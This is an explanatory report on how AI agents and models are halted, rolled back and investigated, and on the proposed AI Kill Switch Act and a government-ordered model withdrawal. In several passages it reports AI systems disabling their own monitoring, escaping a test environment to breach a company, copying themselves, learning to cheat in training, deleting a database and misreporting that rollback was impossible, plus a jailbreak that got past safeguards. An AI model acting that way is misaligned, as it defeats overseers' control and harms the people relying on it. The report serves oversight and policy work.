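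A *saga* requires less of the providers. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that a saga divides a long task into smaller transactions, each with a compensating operation that can undo its effects. For example, cancelling a flight compensates for booking it. If the agent halts after booking the flight but before booking the hotel, a program can cancel the flight or hand the unfinished trip to a person, who may prefer to keep the flight and book the hotel.

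Compensation does not restore the original state exactly. The airline may charge a fee, and the cancellation request can time out just as the booking did. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that compensation gets harder when several agents work at once. If a second agent has already booked a taxi to meet the flight, somebody has to cancel the taxi too.

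If the kill switch has revoked the agent's credentials, the agent can't cancel the flight. Restoring them would defeat the purpose of the switch, so a separate recovery program should cancel the flight, using a key that can cancel bookings but not make them. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running AI agents, likewise requires separate authorisation for any compensating action.

Some effects have no compensation at all, or only a partial one:

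| Effect at the time of the halt | What the company can still do |
|---|---|
| Draft file or uncommitted database entry | Discard it |
| Flight or hotel booking | Cancel it, perhaps for a fee |
| Email waiting in the company's own queue | Delete it |
| Email already sent | Send a correction |
| Bank transfer already completed | Ask for the money back |
| Customer list sent to a stranger | Warn the customers |

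### Two systems that hold actions back

Few agents have any of this machinery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. It also found no work that tested how well an agent's outside actions could be undone after its permission had lapsed, which is the situation after a kill switch revokes its credentials.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts an agent's actions by whether the system can reverse them. In the paper's holiday-booking example, the agent reserves the flight, hotel and car immediately, because Atomix can cancel them. Atomix holds back the confirmation email until the whole task has succeeded. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

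They tested Atomix on 30 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and deliberately caused a fault in 30% of the agent's tool calls. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without leftovers or duplicates. Going back to a checkpoint and replaying the work completed 53%, and the other six methods completed between 0% and 7%. A fault rate of 30% is much higher than a company would normally see, so the results are useful mainly for comparing the methods.

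A separate test counted how many emails went out when the task behind them had failed or been cancelled:

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Atomix with the email wrongly classified | 300 |
| Checkpoint and replay | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Two older methods also sent none, but they needed more code for each tool. The saga did badly because it sends an email first and tries to undo it afterward. The result for the wrong classification is a warning to operators, because the protection works only if a programmer correctly marks every action that can't be undone. Atomix also can't guarantee that two irreversible actions will either both happen or both not happen. If the first email goes out and the second fails, it can only report the problem.

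*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds an agent's outside actions in an outbox and also keeps its changes to local files in a separate copy until it has checked the task as a whole. If the task fails the check, Cordon discards the changed files, cancels the waiting actions and keeps a record for investigators. Before it makes anything final, it writes a list of the planned changes to disk, much like a write-ahead log.

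Cordon undid a failed step in a median of 4 milliseconds, and the agent could then continue its work in all 15 trials. When Chen and colleagues used the restore command of Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, a median of 73 differences remained and the agent could not continue in any trial. Adding a command that deletes leftover files allowed the agent to continue in 12 of 15 trials, but Git still failed to restore file permissions.

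Cordon is suitably cautious after a crash. If the crash interrupts a command and Cordon has only some of the results, it leaves the task for a person to review. It resends an outside action only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Both systems are research prototypes and, like Khan's gate, protect only actions that pass through them. Neither evaluation included an operator's stop order, though a kill switch could use the same command that cancels a failed task.

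### Whether software needs an orderly shutdown

Candea and Fox argue in *Crash-Only Software* (2003) that software should have no separate shutdown procedure. Every system crashes sooner or later, so its developers have to make it recover safely from a crash anyway. They can then stop the software by crashing it and start it by running the recovery procedure, which avoids the extra code and bugs of a second way of stopping.

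"Crash-Only Software" argues for programs that stop only by crashing and start only by recovering, partly because this can be faster. In an informal comparison, Windows XP took 61 seconds to shut down and restart normally but 48 seconds to restart after a crash, and Red Hat Linux took 104 and 75. Reliability is the better reason. Recovery code normally runs only in rare emergencies, so mistakes in it can stay hidden for years. Crash-only software runs that code at every start, so developers are more likely to find the mistakes early.

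This design also suits kill switches because the off switch is entirely outside the component, as SIGKILL is. An operator who knows a crash will do no damage has less reason to hesitate before using the switch.

Candea and Fox limit their argument to internet services that run in a single data centre and handle short tasks. Most requests must be safe to repeat, and their design doesn't deal with wrong data. The design only partly suits training runs. A run can recover from a crash, but at 100,000 GPUs the recovery is slow and the last checkpoint may be half an hour old.

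Agents fit less well, because many of their actions are unsafe to repeat. A database can discard an unfinished transfer, but an airline ticket stays booked even if the customer's computer crashes. *Agent libOS* describes a similar gap in Durable Functions, a system for long-running programs. The developers of Durable Functions proved that it recovers from faults as if they had never happened, but the proof excludes calls to outside services, because repeated attempts can create duplicates.

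Candea and Fox are therefore mostly right about a system's internal state. Developers should assume that SIGKILL may arrive at any moment and make sure the data survives it. An orderly halt is still useful because it saves recent work and leaves less uncertainty about which outside actions finished, but the system should never depend on having time for one.

### Block first, save afterwards

A grace period gives a harmful system more time to do harm. An agent that sends ten requests a second could send another 300 during Kubernetes's default grace period of 30 seconds. One coding agent reportedly deleted a company's database and its backups in nine seconds. But stopping an agent immediately with SIGKILL erases its working memory, which may hold the best evidence of what went wrong.

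The operator can avoid choosing between speed and order by separating the agent's outside actions from its process. For a suspect agent, the sequence would be:

1. Block its outside actions and revoke its credentials.
2. Pause its process from outside, so that it stops running but its memory stays intact.
3. Copy the memory, the logs and the list of unfinished work.
4. End the process with SIGKILL.
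5. Have a separate recovery program or a person settle the unfinished work.

After the first step, the agent can't do more damage through the blocked routes, and the remaining steps can take as long as they need. The sequence leaves out SIGTERM because that signal triggers the agent's own shutdown code, which an attacker may have changed. For routine maintenance, when the agent isn't under suspicion, the ordinary graceful halt is better.

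Blocking first can leave a task half done, such as a trip with a flight booked but no hotel. This usually does little harm, but sometimes a half-finished task is dangerous. If a hospital's scheduling agent has removed a patient from one operating list and not yet added her to another, she may miss her operation. The hospital should decide in advance which of these tasks must be finished, and assign them to the recovery program or a member of staff.

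A training run needs a slightly different block. The developer can cut the model off from the internet and its tools but leave the connection to storage open so that the run can save a last checkpoint.

### Preserving evidence

Incident investigators will want the agent's conversation and working memory, a timestamped record of its tool calls with their request identifiers, and everything it had read, including any forged invoice. They also need the exact model version, its instructions and settings, the anomaly scores that led to the stop, and independent records from the bank or airline.

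Automatic restarts can overwrite much of this, so the company should disable them until the copying is complete. It should keep the copies where neither the agent nor its everyday administrators can change them. In the *Agents of Chaos* experiment, an impostor persuaded an agent to delete its conversation records. A *hash*, a short code calculated from a file's contents, helps detect later changes, because a changed file would almost certainly produce a different code. The law may require the company to keep some of these records.

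Evidence saved from a stopped system can be dangerous. A copy of the agent's memory may contain working passwords, and the instructions hidden in a forged invoice could mislead the next AI system that reads them. The last checkpoint of a harmful model is a complete copy of that model, so the developer has to guard it as carefully as the original.

### Checks before resuming

Before the booking agent restarts, the company should compare the agent's log with the airline's and hotel's records. It can then mark each unfinished action as completed, not carried out or unknown, and hold the unknown ones until someone has resolved them. The company should also test its rollback procedure before an incident, so that it already knows whether the procedure works. Replit's agent wrongly told its user that a rollback was impossible.

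The agent's saved state may also be out of date. *Always-On Agents* warns that a restarted agent may use the same approval twice. Suppose a manager approved one flight, the agent bought it, and the company then restored a copy of the agent from before the purchase. In that copy the approval still looks unused, so the agent could buy another ticket. The company should check approvals against a current record outside the agent, and ask for new ones if prices or plans have changed.

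A training run's latest checkpoint may load without an error and still contain wrong numbers, because faulty chips sometimes produce incorrect results without any warning. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that this happened every week or two while the company was training its Gemini models. In a Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from such numerical errors to seven machines. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million.

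Meta looks for such machines by repeating a short piece of training under settings that should always give the same result. If the resulting checkpoints differ, a machine is probably faulty. A developer can also rerun a few steps from an older checkpoint and compare the results with the original log. This requires keeping several checkpoints, since the newest ones may all contain the error.

Developers also need older checkpoints when the model's behaviour caused the stop. If a model had gradually learned to cheat on its tasks, as OpenAI found in one of its runs, the last checkpoint would have the same habit. The developer would have to test earlier checkpoints, go back to one from before the problem appeared, and change the training so the model didn't learn to cheat again.

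Finally, the operator has to decide how quickly to resume. Candea and Fox warn that a flood of repeated requests can overload a component that is still recovering and make it fail again. When the accounts agent restarts, a long queue of invoices will probably be waiting, and paying them at full speed could look like another anomaly and trigger the switch. The company could start with five payments an hour, have the accountant check each one against the bank's records, and raise the limit after a full day without errors.

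## The case for requiring a kill switch: a 2026 model withdrawal and the AI Kill Switch Act

The wholesale company can decide for itself when to stop its agent. In June 2026 the US government made that decision for Anthropic by ordering it to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable AI models. Anthropic was able to shut the models off, but it could not limit the shutdown to foreign nationals. It also disputed the government's evidence and the process behind the order.

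### Nine hours in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public, and classifiers (smaller AI systems that check each exchange) blocked potentially dangerous requests.

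On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted the government. According to a source at Anthropic, the government phoned the company at 1 pm the next day and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not take them down, and a written order arrived at 5.21 pm. The order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 pm.

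The stop left Anthropic's other models running. To limit it by nationality as well, the company would have needed to verify its customers' identities in advance, which would have meant collecting a lot of personal data for a kind of stop it had no particular reason to expect.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood the technique to consist mostly of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom it shared Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government's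 response seemed out of proportion to the findings.

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the order would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. An official said other models were not a comparable threat because they were less capable than Mythos. The government may therefore have worried more about what else the bypass might unlock than about what it had already produced.

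The legal basis was also unclear. Perez notes that the government never published the directive or said which law it relied on. An executive order issued earlier that month stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of new AI models, yet one person told Axios that the episode had created "a de-facto licensing regime".

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

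### What the bill would require

On 23 July two members of the House of Representatives, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced H.R. 9917, a bill that would give the government a dedicated power to stop AI systems. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, or it operates a system that incorporates one.
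- It offers that technology to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The Act would exempt systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. It would not cover the wholesale company, but it might cover the provider of the company's model.

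The Department of Homeland Security would have to issue rules for these companies within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Each company would need to be able to stop its model from producing output, cut off users' access to it, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. It would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it.

If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that a covered incident had occurred, the Secretary could order the company to act. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that the company would carry out the order itself, and that the department would get no direct access to its servers. An incident would count if the AI system did any of the following:

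- sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- behaved in an unintended way that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

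Only the second trigger sets a minimum level of harm. The OpenAI agents that disabled their own monitoring during coding jobs in October would probably have met the fourth trigger, although the bill might not have applied for other reasons. It makes sense to treat such behaviour as a warning, but a trigger this broad is little help in deciding how drastic the response should be.

The bill deals with this by requiring every order to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. It lists milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), a press release from Ted Lieu's office, describes the bill as establishing a graduated framework, but under the bill's text the department would only have to consider including one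 in its rules.

After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would verify this through an audit, an inspection or a similar check. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer, with silence counting as a refusal. The order would stay in force throughout, so if the company used its full 48 hours, its model could be offline for a week before it got an answer. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

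The maximum penalty would be $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. A company that barely met the revenue condition would earn about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so the larger fine would quickly outweigh the benefit of staying online. The bill does not specify when an order ends or what a company must show before it can restart.

### Two incidents the bill might miss

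The bill's text doesn't clearly cover either the Fable withdrawal or the Hugging Face breach, although Lieu's office claims that the bill addresses the problems behind both.

Officials feared that attackers might misuse Fable. Nobody had reported that it had resisted a shutdown, hidden anything from a monitor or caused a disaster. The bill's examples mostly describe systems acting against instructions or escaping controls, although a lawyer could argue that a model tricked into finding security flaws is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. The emergency power also requires an incident to have already occurred. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a supporter of the bill, describes it as letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". That would be a broader power than the text provides.

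Another possible problem is that the revenue condition would exempt every new model at first if it applies to each model separately. Fable, for example, had been on sale for three days, so it had earned nothing in the previous calendar year. The department could probably fix this in its required annual update of the definitions.

The Hugging Face breach may not qualify as a covered incident, which must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is a deliberate search for a system's weaknesses). According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), citing Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the breach began in an internal OpenAI test of an unreleased model.

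The bill may cover the model even though it was unreleased. The bill applies only to companies that offer AI to others, as OpenAI does, but it defines a covered system only by the cost of its computing power. The exclusion for testing is a bigger obstacle to applying the bill. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left that environment, so the government could argue that the test was over. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the agents were still trying to complete the task it had set them.

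Excluding tests makes sense because developers would otherwise have to report a covered incident whenever a test provoked the behaviour it was designed to detect, and they might then test less. Congress could keep the exclusion but end it as soon as a system acts outside the test environment.

Even then, an order would have come too late to prevent the breach. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, according to Perez, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, the government would not have known which company to give an order to.

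On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, Broadband Breakfast reports, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), published on 4 December, lists a kill switch among the leading proposals but finds no clear consensus on which ideas could become law. If the bill doesn't pass before the session ends, it will lapse and somebody will have to reintroduce it. Lieu would be well placed to do that, because Democrats take control of the House in January and have elected him to their fourth-highest post there.

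### Laws, proposals and promises

The EU has already passed a law that requires a stop function, but the duty does not apply yet. Under Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act, the person overseeing a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

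The system's provider has to make the stop possible, and the organisation using the system assigns someone to oversee it. Perez notes that no public authority can order that person to stop the system. However, Article 93 allows the European Commission to require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power is closer to the one in the American bill, and it covers models like Fable.

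California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in 2024. Its bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to promptly shut down a training run, the model itself and any derivatives they controlled. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would do this and consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The AI Kill Switch Act goes further in one respect. It would give a public authority power over an AI system in operation, which Perez says no earlier American proposal would have done.

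The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 voluntarily promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its most serious risks below limits set in advance. The promise covers what to build and release, so it does little when a model already in use starts to misbehave.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who can order or carry out a stop |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Law, but not yet applicable | The person overseeing the system |
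| EU AI Act, Article 93(1)(c) | Law | The European Commission, by having a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| Vietnam's AI law, Article 12 | Law, in force since March 2026 | The company after a serious incident, or a state agency |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposal in committee | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | The developer |
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary promise | The company, by withholding a model |
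| White House accord of September 2026 | Voluntary promise | Nobody, since it covers only controls and audits |

Seven of the forty instruments Perez surveyed contain a binding requirement to stop something, and only three of those concern an AI system in operation: the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's law and an older Korean law. The Korean law lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because no dedicated institution supports it.

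The figure of seven in forty makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which deal with essentially the same problem, and nine are technical standards or company commitments, which could not bind anyone as a law does. Counting the chatbot laws as one would give seven in 28. That is still few, and some of the seven have little to do with dangerous AI. California's law, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence if the customer removes the system's ability to label AI-generated content.

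Perez also claims that no leading developer's safety framework provides for halting a model that is already running. This seems fair for the frameworks he examined. Anthropic's policy covers delaying development and deployment, Google DeepMind's covers withholding a model before release, and OpenAI's covers halting further development. But the claim is out of date as a description of what companies do. In August 2026 OpenAI published its rule for pausing an activity after a serious alarm, and in November it announced Control Room, which can cut off a running research job.

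Those measures apply only to OpenAI's own research and testing. For public models, Anthropic has promised to begin "preliminary mitigations" immediately after confirming the most severe kind of jailbreak, but these do not have to include withdrawing the model. Perez's criticism therefore still applies to models in public use. The Fable withdrawal showed that a company can take such a model offline within hours, but it did not show that the company has decided when it would do so without an order.

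### Counting stops in 1,213 incidents

To find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then classified the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. For each incident they recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been possible. After Perez removed the incidents in which AI was only incidental, 1,213 remained:

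| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company or other private organisation stopped the system | 76 |
| A government agency stopped it | 58 |
| A court stopped it | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off stopped it in real time | 32 |
| No stop, although one was available | 340 |
| No stop, mainly because nobody had the legal authority | 506 |
| No stop, mainly because the technology was missing | 126 |

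The last three rows add up to 972 incidents, or 80%. Only the 32 technical cut-offs involved a kill switch in the usual sense.

These figures don't show how many harms a kill switch would have prevented. The database collects things that went wrong, and accidents that a switch prevents seldom make the news. Some of the harms also happened too fast for an official to intervene, as in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry that its cameras had failed to distinguish from the bright sky. Perez also generally classified deepfakes and similar content as cases of missing legal authority, but shutting down the model that made a fake video doesn't remove the copies already online.

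The classifications are uncertain too. The two models' classifications of what had stopped the system matched in about 80% of the retained incidents, but their classifications of whether a stop had been feasible matched in only about 60%. Perez settled the disagreements with rules he had fixed in advance and decided the cases involving agents or physical harm himself. He also checked 24 of the harder cases in which the classifications had matched, and changed five. The study classified none of the 1,213 incidents as impossible to stop even in principle, so it evidently defined a possible stop generously.

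The evidence on AI agents is especially limited. Perez's finding that agents mostly lacked the technical means to be stopped rests on 35 incidents. The technology was missing in 30 of them, and 23 of those involved vehicles or robots. Only six involved software agents, the kind of system that has prompted most of the recent proposals.

The study gives some reason to consider more than the switch. Institutions did most of the stopping, and in 340 cases somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. A law that only required companies to build a switch would have made no difference in those cases.

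### Why require one by law

Supporters of a legal duty argue that AI can do harm faster than people can react, so the means of stopping it must already exist. This is a good reason to require companies to build a shutdown capability into their own systems. It is a weaker reason for a government order, because the Fable withdrawal took nine hours from the first deadline call even though everyone knew which company and models were involved.

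Some harms are also irreversible. Nobody can reliably recall a model's weights once they have been copied to a stranger's computer, or bring back people killed in an attack that AI helped to plan. The bill only partly follows the rule that a large enough loss justifies stopping a system even when the harm is unlikely, because the government would have to wait for an incident before ordering a stop. But hiding from a monitor and resisting a shutdown both count as incidents, and either could happen well before any serious damage.

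Other safeguards can fail as well. Anthropic acknowledges that making a model completely resistant to jailbreaks does not appear possible today. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, says in the sponsors' press release that in controlled tests, advanced models have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. If training and classifiers may both fail, somebody should be able to turn the model off. But the developer's switch would not stop a copy on an outside server, so the risk of copying is also a reason to use the switch early.

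The need for a law requiring companies to build a kill switch is less obvious. Mark Beall, the president of the AI Policy Network, argues that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers from those who can't. If he is right, companies already have a commercial reason to build the switch. A law matters more when stopping a system would lose the company money or damage its reputation. Anthropic kept Fable online when officials asked it to withdraw the model. It may have been right about the evidence, but a company with so much at stake shouldn't be the only judge of that.

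### Objections and replies

Critics can object that modern AI has no single off switch, since the model, tools and outside services that an agent uses often have different owners. Perez therefore proposes a duty to maintain a way to stop each of them, along with emergency powers over the underlying infrastructure. The AI Kill Switch Act mainly covers the largest providers, but it would still be useful because cutting off a model stops every agent that depends on it from getting new output.

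A shutdown can also hurt people who depend on the system. Anthropic says it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, who lost it within hours of the order. They could switch to the company's older models, which reduced the disruption, but a hospital or a bank that had built its software around one model might need days to test a replacement. The bill sensibly provides for moving services to a backup or an earlier version. This would work only if customers had prepared and tested the alternative beforehand, and the bill does not require them to.

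The power could also be abused. Bove reports that the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. A company that has had such a dispute with the government has reason to worry that the next order could be a reprisal, though this doesn't show that the June order was one.

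The reply is that the government stopped Fable without such a law, and a statute would at least define the grounds for an order, require a report to Congress and give the courts a standard for reviewing the order. This seems right, but the bill's protections are weak where speed matters. The Secretary who issued the order would also decide the first appeal, and the bill sets no deadline for the report. An order that expired after, say, three days unless a court extended it would be harder to abuse and would still allow an immediate response to a real emergency.

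Finally, a legal requirement might give false assurance. A company could build a switch, show it to inspectors and then release riskier products because it has one. The bill requires companies to maintain the capability but doesn't expressly require them to test it, and the department's duty to verify begins only after an emergency order. Regular drills would be an obvious addition to the rules, but a successful drill doesn't guarantee that a switch will work the next time. The breakers at Salem opened correctly two days before they failed.

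### Who agrees on what

The idea that somebody should be able to stop a dangerous AI system has wide support. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of American voters, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll probably reflects public opinion fairly well, though a bill's sponsors have an interest in quoting favourable polls. It also measured support for companies being able to shut down their systems, not for a government official being able to make them do it. AP reports a September poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, which is a separate question.

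Some opponents of the Fable order accept in principle that the government should have the power to stop a model. Anthropic wants officials to be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, dismisses the supposed jailbreak as just a request to fix some code, but argues that the White House needs to be able to demand that a model like Fable go offline if it has a good reason. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, has called for the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

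The five organisations that Lieu's office lists as supporters of the bill all campaign on AI policy or safety, and some consider it only a start. ControlAI says more work is needed to address the risk of human extinction. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed permanently banning superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence, and the group Irreplaceable wants to halt all development of the most advanced models. A kill switch wouldn't satisfy either, because companies could keep developing these systems.

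President Trump has resisted rules that might slow the industry and has encouraged it to police itself. The accord he signed with the heads of six technology companies in September is voluntary and has no provision for stopping a running system. But his administration had forced Fable offline three months earlier. The White House evidently thinks the government should sometimes be able to stop a model, even if it doesn't want a law specifying when.

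The AI Kill Switch Act had only one cosponsor, Moran, when Perez described it in October. Lau and colleagues report that Moran has since become a co-chair of a new House caucus on AI safety, which has more than two dozen members from both parties. A competing proposal, the FRONTIER Act, covers audits and incident reporting. Lawmakers could plausibly agree that the largest developers must be able to shut down their own models, but they would find it harder to agree on who may order a shutdown and how much evidence that person needs.
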